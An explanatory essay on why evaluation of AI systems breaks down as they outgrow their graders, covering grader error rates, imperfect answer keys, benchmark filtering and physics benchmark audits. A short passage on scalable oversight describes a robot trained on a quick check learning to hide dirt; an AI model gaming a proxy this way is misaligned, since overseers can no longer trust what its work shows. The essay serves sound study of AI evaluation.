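# Why evaluation breaks down as AI systems surpass their evaluators

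## What an evaluation needs and when a system surpasses its evaluator

An evaluation is a procedure for finding out how well an AI system does a task. Developers rely on evaluations to tell whether a new model improves on the last one, and outsiders rely on them to learn what a model can and cannot do. The evaluator is whoever or whatever sets the task and decides how well the system did it, whether a person, a program or another AI system. Almost every evaluation compares what the system did with something the evaluator already trusts. For most of the field's history, the evaluator knew the task better than the system did, and evaluation starts to break down when this is no longer true.

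### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation begins with a task, which is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria (Anthropic engineering post, January 2026). The system gives an answer, which can be a single number or the result of hours of work on a computer. A grader marks the answer right or wrong, or better or worse, often by checking it against an answer key written beforehand. The marks on all the tasks add up to an aggregate score. A fixed set of tasks with its marking rules is a benchmark. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the sequence of dataset, answer key and grading the standard paradigm of machine learning.

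One example is HumanEval, a set of programming problems from OpenAI. Chip Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* reproduces one of its tasks, which asks for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The grader runs the system's code on seven prepared cases and accepts it only if every output is correct. A task counts as solved if any of k attempts passes all its cases, so a model that solves five out of ten tasks with three attempts at each has a pass@3 score of 50%. People chose the seven cases, and code with a bug that doesn't affect any of them will pass. This is a false acceptance, where a wrong answer is marked as right, while a false rejection is a right answer marked as wrong.

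Five things can give an evaluator reason to trust a score. The most familiar is an answer key written by experts. In Huyen's example, fraud analysts label transactions as fraudulent or honest, and developers compare the model's output with the labels. The second is the verdict of a judge who reads the answer, which is used where a task has no single right answer. The third is a mechanical check that needs no reader, such as running code or having a computer confirm that a completed puzzle obeys its rules. The fourth is an outcome in the world, such as how much money the fraud detector saved. The fifth is a comparison between systems, such as a game between two chess programs.

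Answer keys and verdicts carry the limits of the people who supply them, and automating the judge does not change that. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes this point about judges trained on human preferences. Such a judge can apply one standard to a great many answers, but the standard still comes from the data and criteria that people provided. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. That is a good result for a substitute, but agreement with people cannot show whether the judge is right where the people are wrong.

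### The capability gap

The capability gap is how much better the evaluated system is than the evaluator at a given task. It depends on both the system and the evaluator, and for the same pair it can be wide on one task and absent on another. Huyen observes that most people can tell when a first grader's sum is wrong, but few can do the same for doctoral mathematics. She compares developers who already have to assess models that outperform them to a student marking the teacher's solution.

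A system can therefore surpass its evaluator long before it surpasses the best humans. Developers sometimes choose a weaker evaluator deliberately. Careful human oversight costs too much to apply to everything a model does, so they use a cheaper AI judge for most of the work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that such judges will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee.

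An evaluator can be less capable than a system and still evaluate it, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Someone who could never find the two prime factors of a very long number can check proposed factors by multiplying them. A specialist who cannot say which option is correct may still know that one of them is wrong, and *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) builds an evaluation method on such partial labels.

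Experiments on hard mathematics mostly support this. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to open-ended problems and then checked their own work step by step, and human annotators graded both the solutions and the checks. All three models consistently judged a higher share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This comparison somewhat overstates their skill at checking, because a model that approved every step would agree with the annotators exactly as often as its steps were right. Only accuracy above that level shows skill. Marro and colleagues found a larger contrast among eight models. Using a stronger model, GPT-5.4-high, as a stand-in for the truth, they estimated the reliability of the models' criticisms at 0.88 to 0.96, while the correctness of their answers ranged from 0.16 to 0.99. Both results come from mathematics, where a critic can usually point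 to the specific place where an argument goes wrong.

### A test that is too easy and a grader that is wrong

Scores can stop being informative even without a capability gap. If a test is too easy, the grader marks everything correctly, but the best systems all score near the top. This problem, called saturation, is very common, and the remedy is to use harder questions. Huyen notes that GLUE, a language benchmark from 2018, lasted about a year before its makers needed a successor. By Marro and colleagues' count, it took roughly three years for a model to score above 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems from 2021.

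Harder questions don't correct a grader's errors. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) describes this problem in search tasks that ask for every item of some kind. If the people who compiled the answer key missed some valid items, an agent that finds them loses marks, while a mediocre agent that misses the same items gets full credit. Anthropic reports a small example from its own testing, in which a model "failed" an evaluation as written because it had found a better solution for the user than the test's designers had in mind.

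The two conditions are easy to confuse from scores alone. If six answers in a key of a hundred are wrong, a flawless system scores 94%, and a reader may well conclude that it got six questions wrong. One condition can also lead to the other. Evaluators respond to saturation by writing harder questions, so the answers come closer to the limit of what they know. According to Marro and colleagues, each new generation of mathematics benchmarks has required more specialised expertise to create and more effort to verify.

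### Grandmasters as graders

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim uses chess to show how a good grader can become useless without changing. His example is set in 1970, when Mac Hack VI, an early chess program, plays decently but cannot compete with grandmasters. To measure progress, researchers ask grandmasters to mark the program's moves and count how often it finds the best one, or at least avoids a blunder. This works very well because a weak program that disagrees with a grandmaster is almost always wrong, so agreement with grandmasters rises with playing strength.

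Manheim thinks the method would have worked for decades and then begun to fail in the late 1990s, because grandmasters do not always choose the winning move. Ten years later, when every engine was stronger than the best humans, the marks would have been meaningless. An engine slightly better than the world champion and one vastly better will both depart from the grandmaster's choices, and the grandmaster cannot tell whether a different move is a deep improvement or a mistake. The stronger engine might even get the lower mark because it would differ from the grandmaster more often.

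As Manheim says, nobody measured chess programs this way. Engines play one another, and a win counts whether or not any human understands the moves. Observers know from these games that programs did not become far better than the top grandmasters until about a decade after Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s. The thought experiment matters for fields that offer no such contest, and Manheim's main worry is medicine. Suppose an AI system detects a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see one. The answer key lists the patient as healthy, so the system is marked wrong, and the error in the key is discovered only if someone checks a year later whether the patient fell ill. Treatment is even harder to evaluate, because if the system recommends a drug that doctors consider unsuitable, they will refuse to give it, and the outcome that would have shown the system was right never occurs.

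Even a good outcome measure may not show how far a system's ability extends. Manheim judges from accident counts that self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers, but the cars keep to the speed limit, so nobody learns whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. He offers no data for these cases, but his arguments about what an evaluator could notice seem hard to fault.

### The argument in steps

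Put in order, the reasoning from a widening gap to a meaningless score runs as follows.

1. The system improves at a task faster than its evaluator does, so the capability gap widens. (An empirical claim.)
2. Past some size of gap, the evaluator can no longer reliably recognise which answers are right, even with the answers on the table. (An empirical claim, and the size will differ from field to field.)
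3. The mistakes that the system still makes become harder to spot, while more of its correct answers look wrong to the evaluator or are missing from the key. (An empirical claim.)
4. No mechanical check, outcome or contest can take the evaluator's place at this task, or none at a bearable cost. (An empirical claim.)
5. The grader's mistakes therefore depend on how capable the system is, and they need not cancel out when one compares a stronger system with a weaker one. (This follows from steps 2 to 4.)
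6. Once those mistakes are as large as the real differences between systems, a higher score is no longer good evidence of a better system, and a flat score is no longer good evidence that progress has stopped. (This is arithmetic, given step 5.)

The argument depends on its first four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first half of step 3 has the most direct support. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had a range of language models judge answers written by other models, weak and strong. Most of the judges were good at recognising correct answers, with rates mostly above 0.7. But they caught wrong answers less often when a more capable model had written them, in all three domains tested and for nearly every judge. Weak models contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to spot, whereas a strong model that misses a case early on reasons consistently from the mistake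 to a tidy but wrong solution. The judges in this experiment were AI systems, so the result may not extend to human graders.

*Hard2Verify* weakens the case for step 2, since a grader that can recognise correct answers it couldn't produce can handle a larger gap between itself and the system. Neither experiment can show how much larger, because both needed trustworthy labels to count the judges' errors and so used tasks where somebody could still determine the right answer. Step 4 has to be argued separately for each task, since it is false for chess but plausible for much of medicine.

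### From costly supervision to the post-comprehension regime

The worry was initially that evaluation takes too much time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem of "scalable oversight" with the example of a robot that cleans an office. The ideal measure of its work is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. The user is able to make that judgment but doesn't have time to do it for every training example. Developers therefore substitute a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on that check may learn to hide the dirt.

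By 2023 researchers were also writing about people's inability to evaluate some outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a critique of training models on people's ratings, listed as a fundamental limitation that people give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, used the heading of scalable oversight to cover both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the problem that some behaviour is too complex to evaluate easily.

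Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) extended the worry about supervision to measurement. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, they asked how anyone could evaluate a superhuman model if humans are "poor proxies for ground truth". They also used chess to draw a distinction that Manheim's example depends on. People can judge a chess engine's overall play by whether it wins, but they cannot find the mistakes in its individual moves, because no human knows the right ones. They proposed looking for contradictions between a model's answers, which can expose an error without revealing which answer is wrong.

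Marro and colleagues define the post-comprehension regime as one in which current ways of benchmarking can no longer measure any significant improvement in the best language models, and at least one of four conditions holds. They write that this shift is happening now. Their experiment does not quite establish that, because human adjudicators with degrees in mathematics or computer science settled the disputed claims in about 90 hours, and they acknowledge that they cannot study superhuman evaluation directly. Their case rests on the trend in benchmarks and on an argument for each condition.

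Condition A1 is that people cannot reliably write questions at the frontier. A useful question must be too hard for current models, have a definite answer and take a reasonable amount of effort to write. Research mathematicians reportedly spent months writing the few hundred problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Making questions longer or more complicated is a poor substitute because it often adds ambiguity faster than difficulty.

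Under condition A2, there is no ground truth to grade against, because people cannot practically verify a reference answer even when a model proposes one. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* gives the example of listing every radio show of a niche virtual singer. Annotators without special knowledge will tend to miss the same shows, so their agreement is weak evidence that their lists are complete, and none of them could confirm that a longer list is complete.

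Under condition A3, it becomes infeasible for the grader to judge an answer as a whole. Marro and colleagues contrast confirming that a 50-page proof is entirely valid with checking whether one step follows from the step before. A mathematician may be able to check that step in an afternoon but never be able to verify the whole proof. Marro and colleagues' own method, critique-resilient benchmarking, requires people to make only the smaller kind of judgement.

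The last condition, A4, is that difficulty labels lose their meaning. A problem may look hard because it demands a new idea, because it assumes background the labeller lacks, or because its author forgot to specify the domain of a function and so it has no answer. The labeller would have to solve the problem, or come close, to tell these cases apart. If every model fails the question with the missing domain, that question can stay in the benchmark for years labelled "very hard".

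## How grading errors limit what a score can show

If a grader's error rates are known, simple arithmetic gives their effect on a score. Let p be the system's true accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. Let a be the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts, and b the share of its right answers that the grader rejects. Epidemiologists worked out the same arithmetic decades ago for medical tests. They call 1 − b the sensitivity and 1 − a the specificity.

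### From true accuracy to observed score

A system earns marks both for right answers that the grader accepts and for wrong answers that the grader accepts by mistake. Its observed score s is therefore

s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

which is the same as

s = a + p(1 − a − b)

Suppose a grader accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones. The expected score then rises linearly with accuracy, from a for a system that gets everything wrong to 1 − b for a perfect one. If a is 5% and b is 10%, those scores are 5% and 90%. The two kinds of error cancel when accuracy equals a/(a + b), and scores are too high below that point and too low above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This grader overstates a system's accuracy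 when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is higher.

False rejections alone can greatly lower a score. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) ran a data-analysis agent called LAMBDA on 153 questions with numerical answers, and a human reviewer judged 72 of its answers correct. None of three automatic graders accepted a wrong answer. The crudest took the last number in the agent's output as its answer and recognised only 19 of the 72 correct answers, while the other two recognised 62 and 70. The same work would therefore have scored 12%, 41% or 46%, depending on the grader. The scores alone would not have shown that these errors came mostly from trouble finding the answer in a long output, which is unrelated to any capability gap.

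### Real differences shrink

Suppose that a grader has the same error rates for two systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂. Subtracting one score from the other gives

s₁ − s₂ = (1 − a − b)(p₁ − p₂)

Every true difference is multiplied by 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. The index is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, in which case the scores contain no information about accuracy.

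Suppose two systems that are right 95% and 99% of the time each answer 500 test questions. The standard error of the gap between their scores, s₁ and s₂, is the typical size of the chance error in that gap. If the two sets of results are independent, it equals √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)]/500).

| | Perfect grader | a = 5%, b = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of the 95% system | 95.0% | 85.8% |
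| Expected score of the 99% system | 99.0% | 89.2% |
| Gap | 4.0 points | 3.4 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.07 points | 2.09 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 3.7 | 1.6 |

Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they call it real, so the imperfect grader turns a clear result into an inconclusive one. The gap shrinks by only 15%. Most of the loss of clarity comes from extra noise, because scores in the high eighties vary much more from one set of questions to another than scores near 100%. In this case, the grader's errors don't mislead anyone about which system is better, and an evaluator could get back to 3.7 standard errors by using about 2,640 questions instead of 500.

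### Correcting a score

Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

p = (s − a)/(1 − a − b)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 94.1% of infected people and negative for 96.9% of uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. However, its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero or nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 96.9% figure, which the validation study estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

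The correction divides by 1 − a − b, so it fails when that value is zero and becomes very unstable near zero. It can also give impossible results. If a is 5% and b is 10%, an observed score of 92% implies an accuracy of 102%, so either the error rates are wrong or the system happened to get favorable questions. Most importantly, the error rates must hold for the answers being scored. Edwards and colleagues note that researchers often lack suitable information about these rates, which may be the largest barrier to using the method.

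Lee and colleagues use the correction for AI graders. People mark a sample of answers, and comparing their marks with the grader's gives estimates of a and b. If the sample contains m₀ wrong answers and m₁ right ones, and the test itself has n questions, the squared standard error of the corrected accuracy is roughly

[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)²a(1 − a)/m₀ + p²b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)²

Adding test questions reduces only the first term. For the 99% system above, an evaluator who estimated b from 100 right answers would have a standard error of about 3.5 points even with unlimited test questions. The method also assumes that people judge answers correctly. That assumption is reasonable when an AI grader stands in for an expert, but not when the system being tested has surpassed the experts too.

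### Who is at fault when the system and the key disagree

A grader that uses an answer key blames the system for every disagreement. How often this is fair depends on the system's accuracy. Suppose that a share e of the key's answers are wrong, that the key and the system make mistakes independently, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer, as they must on a yes-or-no question. The key is then at fault in this share of disagreements:

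ep / [ep + (1 − e)(1 − p)]

With 5% of the key wrong, 10,000 questions would produce these disagreements on average:

| System's true accuracy | Key wrong, system right | System wrong, key right | Share where the key is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 350 | 2,850 | 11% |
| 90% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 99% | 495 | 95 | 84% |

The key's mistakes hardly matter for the 70% system. At 95%, the system is as accurate as the key, so a mark of "wrong" is equally likely to be the mistake of either. Above 95%, it is usually the key's mistake. In practice, the system and the key may be wrong on the same hard questions. Disagreements then become rarer, but an even larger share of them comes from mistakes by whichever of the two is less accurate.

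Medical researchers faced this problem first, in measuring new diagnostic tests against a reference test, traditionally the best one available. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that they assume the reference is always right, so they attribute any disagreement to the new test. For chlamydia, the reference was long a laboratory culture, in which technicians try to grow the bacterium in living cells. Newer tests detect the bacterium by copying its genetic material. *Chlamydia trachomatis and Genital Mycoplasmas* estimates that culture in an experienced laboratory finds only about 85% of the infections that the newer tests find. When a newer test found an infection that culture had missed, a comparison with culture would have counted it as a false alarm.

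The distortion can be very large. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, simulated a new test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. They compared it with a worse reference, which had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%, in a population where 30% of patients had the disease. Judged against that reference, the new test appears to detect only about 53% of cases. Almost half of the patients the reference classifies as ill are healthy, and the new test's correct negative results for them are counted as missed cases.

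A correction developed by Staquet and colleagues recovered the true figures in this simulation, but it requires knowing the reference test's error rates, and it fails if the two tests tend to make the same mistakes. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also re-examined a cell test for precancerous lesions that researchers had judged against biopsy, which misses about a quarter of cases. The cell test's estimated sensitivity was 65% without the correction and 89% with it, but the higher figure is right only if the two tests' errors are independent.

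One remedy is to recheck the cases where the tests disagree. *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* did this for a new test for sexually transmitted infections. In 52 disagreements, a third test agreed with the new test 34 times and with the reference test 18 times. But the third test used the same DNA preparation as the other two, so a fault in the preparation could have caused errors in all three.

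Rechecking only the cases where a new test and the reference test disagree leaves their shared mistakes in place, and any verdict that changes can only improve the new test's measured accuracy. According to *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, this practice may have inflated accuracy estimates for chlamydia tests. Benchmark maintainers run the same risk if they review only the questions that leading models fail.

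Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, propose focusing on the clinical consequences of choosing between a new test and the current standard. They would use a "fair umpire", a third test that can be imperfect as long as it distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones and doesn't favour either of the other two. This seems sensible to me for AI evaluation too, though a fair umpire is hard to find when all the available judges miss the same errors.

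### How the better system can score lower

So far the grader has had the same error rates for every system, but a capability gap can make these rates differ between systems. Suppose that system A gets 80% of the questions right and the grader can recognise all of those answers as correct. System B gets 90% right, but 20 of those 90 percentage points come from answers that the grader can't reliably recognise as correct, and the grader rejects 60% of them. If the grader never accepts a wrong answer, A scores 80%. B loses 12 points and scores 78%, so it ranks below A despite answering more questions correctly.

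The ranking reverses because the grader's error on B (12 points) is larger than B's real lead (10 points). If the grader rejected fewer than half of the difficult answers, B would still score higher. In general, the error in a measured gap equals the difference between the errors in the two scores. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) traces this result to epidemiology papers from 1954 and 1977 and applies it to experiments that compare prompts.

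In one such experiment, an automatic scorer looked for unsupported claims in models' replies to questions about things that don't exist. Its overall F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was a respectable 0.916. But on matched cases, it found that a more insistent prompt raised the rate of such claims by 9.3 points, while the reference rater found a rise of only 2.3 points. The reference rater was itself a language model, so the experiment doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

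*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that grading errors depend on relative ability. It used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. Such a judge marks right answers wrong on any question it gets wrong itself, and it gives undeserved credit to models that make the same mistake. Models often share mistakes. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

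Unequal errors don't always matter this much. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference often had little effect on the difference between two medical tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors closely matched the reference's errors and the other test's did not. This could happen in AI evaluation when a judge model grades one model from its own developer and one from another, since Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make more similar mistakes.

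Adding questions to the test cannot correct the ranking of A and B. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, but B loses 12 points no matter how long the test is. With 500 questions, A's false lead of two points is about 0.8 standard errors, so a careful reader would call the result a tie. With 50,000 questions, the lead is almost 8 standard errors, and the same reader would be confident that A is better.

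Grading each answer several times and taking the majority vote can increase the error in a score. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, point out that a majority vote moves a grader's accuracy on each kind of case further from 50%, so accuracy that starts below 50% falls. If the grader has a 60% chance of rejecting each of B's difficult answers, a majority of three independent votes rejects 65% of them and B's score falls to 77%. The score would approach 70% as the number of votes grew.

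### Why the correction fails when error rates differ

A grader's error rates cannot be worked out from the score alone. A score of 78% could come from a perfect grader and a system that is right 78% of the time, or from B and a grader that rejects 13.3% of its right answers. An evaluator who measured the error rates on A's answers would find no errors and leave both scores alone. One who measured them on B's answers and applied them to both systems would put B at 90%, which is correct, but A at 92.3%, which is too high. A shared correction subtracts the same number from both scores and divides by the same factor, so if that factor is positive, the correction widens the gap between the scores but cannot change their order.

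*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. Two AI graders compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but its raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's with one grader and 11.5 points lower with the other. A shared correction widened these deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The graders' values of 1 − a − b were 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's, so they could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. One of the graders was Gemma 4 31B, a newer and larger model from the same family as Gemma 3 12B, so error rates can evidently differ between systems even when the grader is not weaker than the systems it grades.

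Estimating the error rates separately for each system removes this bias but requires many trusted labels. Suppose b is 10% for both the 95% and 99% systems, but the evaluator doesn't know that the rates are equal. If people check the grader on 100 right answers from each system, the corrected gap has a standard error of 4.8 points even with unlimited test questions, which is larger than the 4-point gap itself. Matching the precision of a perfect grader on 500 questions would require checking about 2,000 right answers per system. Having people mark 500 answers from each system, without using the automatic grader, would take fewer labels.

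In Fiedler's biology comparison, separate corrections gave an interval from −64 to +53 points for one grader. A different method, PPI++, starts from human marks on each model's own answers and uses the automatic grader to refine them. It put Gemma ahead by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

Random audits are a more dependable use of human labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated a comparison of four agents in which the grader's errors depended on how each agent approached its task. A shared correction never recovered the full ranking in 250 runs, and its largest bias was 24.5 points. They then had experts mark randomly chosen answers, with known chances of selection, and adjusted the estimates using the differences between the experts' marks and the predicted marks. This reduced the largest bias to below 0.3 points. Because the answers are selected at random, the method works even if nobody understands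 the grader's errors, but the experts' marks have to be right. If the experts also rejected 60% of B's difficult answers, the audit would confirm B's score of 78%.

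## Answer keys that experts cannot write correctly

All the corrections described so far depend on experts who know the right answers, but on the hardest benchmarks, the experts who write the answer keys make mistakes. The usual way of building these benchmarks also leaves a larger share of wrong keys in the finished test than in the first drafts.

### Building a hard benchmark

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, typically at graduate level or on very specialised topics. The questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, who supplied a short answer and a written solution with each one. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and it could go forward only if the models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced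 about 13,000 questions that passed this filter.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. Organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. A $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

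The filter guards against saturation, but it can only compare the models' answers with the contributor's key. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter as a hard one. The contributor therefore can't tell from this result whether the question is difficult or the key is mistaken.

### How the filter concentrates wrong keys

Suppose that contributors write 10,000 draft questions, 3% of which have wrong answer keys, and that a filter removes every question on which a model's answer matches the key. If the model correctly answers 90% of the 9,700 questions with correct keys, the filter removes 8,730 of them and keeps 970. It also keeps nearly all of the 300 questions with wrong keys, because the model matches a wrong key only if it makes the same mistake as the contributor. The final test has about 1,270 questions, and about 24%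 of them have wrong keys.

If e is the share of drafts with wrong keys and p is the model's true accuracy, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − p)]

With e at 3%, a better model makes a worse test:

| Filter model's true accuracy | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Share of final test with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,730 | 300 | 3% |
| 50% | 4,850 | 300 | 6% |
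| 90% | 970 | 300 | 24% |
| 99% | 97 | 300 | 76% |

This resembles the earlier calculation of who is at fault when a system and a key disagree, except that here the benchmark's builders keep only the questions where they disagree. The example somewhat overstates the problem because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the question's author, or picks the key's wrong answer by chance on a multiple-choice question. Ambiguous questions have the opposite effect because they pass the filter even when the key is defensible.

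Reviewers can remove some of the faulty questions after filtering. To bring the share of wrong keys back down to 3%, they would have to find 270 of the 300 faulty questions without discarding any sound ones. Checking the keys before filtering would mean checking 10,000 questions instead of 1,270, which is probably why builders filter first. For Humanity's Last Exam, fewer than one in five attempts produced a question that passed the filter. If every faulty draft passed, the filter alone would have multiplied the share of faulty questions by about five, or by less if some attempts were new versions of the same question.

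### The physics audit

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 47.3% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and 32.3% on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. These scores didn't match the reports of physicists who used such models in their work. To find out why, a team led from Yale audited six physics benchmarks and published the results in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026). The audit covered only questions without images that were meant to have one definite answer.

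Three of the benchmarks (PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics) consist mainly of exercises and exam-style problems, many from public sources. Experts wrote original questions for the other three, which are CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (on condensed matter theory) and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam).

The auditors put each case into one of three categories. In a model error, the question and key are sound and the model's answer is wrong. In a grader error, the question and key are also sound, but the grader rejects a correct answer. On one PHYBench problem, for example, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key gave √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the automatic grader awarded no marks.

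The third category, benchmark error, covers faulty questions as well as faulty keys. One question in HLE-Physics asked for the ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative, but its key was −√2. The question's author did the algebra correctly but made an arithmetic error in the last step, which should have given 2 − √2. A CritPt question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

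For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, each problem had one auditor, who chose it from their own subfield. Auditors were told to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, and they repaired faulty problems where they could. The CritPt auditors were faculty members or researchers endorsed by their supervisors. For the other four benchmarks, physics PhD students selected an area of expertise and could skip up to 15 questions outside it. They saw the question, the answer key, the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review. They examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run, and the team dropped faulty questions without repairing them.

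The table shows the auditors' verdicts and GPT-5.6 Sol's average score before and after correction.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
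| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

On the three public-source benchmarks, the auditors blamed the benchmark or the grader for 148 of 152 failures. Most of these (91) were grader errors, which are weak evidence about whether experts can write correct keys. HLE-Physics gives much stronger evidence, because a faulty question or key accounted for 86 of 98 failures. At least 43% of its text-only questions were therefore faulty, and the true share may be higher, since nobody audited the 104 questions the model passed.

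The errors also affected comparisons between models. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol originally came last of three, 20 points behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. After correction, it came first, though by only 0.3 points. On CritPt, correction increased its lead over Gemini from about 15 points to 33.

### How far to trust the corrected scores

The CMT-Benchmark result is the easiest to interpret because the team used the same automatic grader before and after correction and kept 49 of the 50 questions. The 26-point rise therefore comes mainly from repairs to the questions and keys. The repairs added missing assumptions, which could make a problem easier, but Ansari and colleagues state that they did not simplify the intended physics.

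The rise on HLE-Physics comes from removing questions. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 96 right answers, and 78.7% on 116 questions is about 91. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but the auditors rechecked only the questions GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, so any faulty question it had passed stayed in the test. This also favours GPT-5.6 Sol over the other models, because nobody looked for faulty questions that only the others had failed.

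CritPt's official answers are not public, so the auditors derived their own. Graded against those answers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the original versions of the 56 challenges they could audit. Even if it had failed the remaining 14, its overall score would have been 66%, about twice the published figure, so the choice of questions cannot explain most of the rise.

Ansari and colleagues attribute most of it to differences in evaluation, such as a grader that rejects equivalent answers. That is plausible given what they found on PHYBench, but the official keys could also be wrong. So could the auditors' keys, especially since the auditors were allowed to use AI tools. A separate audit by Anthropic, which Ansari and colleagues describe, offers some reassurance. Experts corrected 31 CritPt problem statements, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. But Anthropic has an interest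 in high scores, and its model, question set and grader all differed from the Yale team's.

Two PhD students audited 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56 of them (29%), which a third review then settled. On 34 of those, they disagreed only about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader, and on the other 22 (11% of the 196), they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. The finding that the model was rarely to blame is therefore more secure than the exact split between bad keys and bad graders. CritPt and CMT-Benchmark had one auditor per problem, so agreement between auditors cannot be measured there.

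### Chemistry, biology and mathematics

Humanity's Last Exam was weak in chemistry and biology as well as physics. In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used one of its agents together with independent experts to audit 321 of the exam's text-only questions in those two subjects (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). They found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official chemistry and biology answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

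FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the benchmark. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

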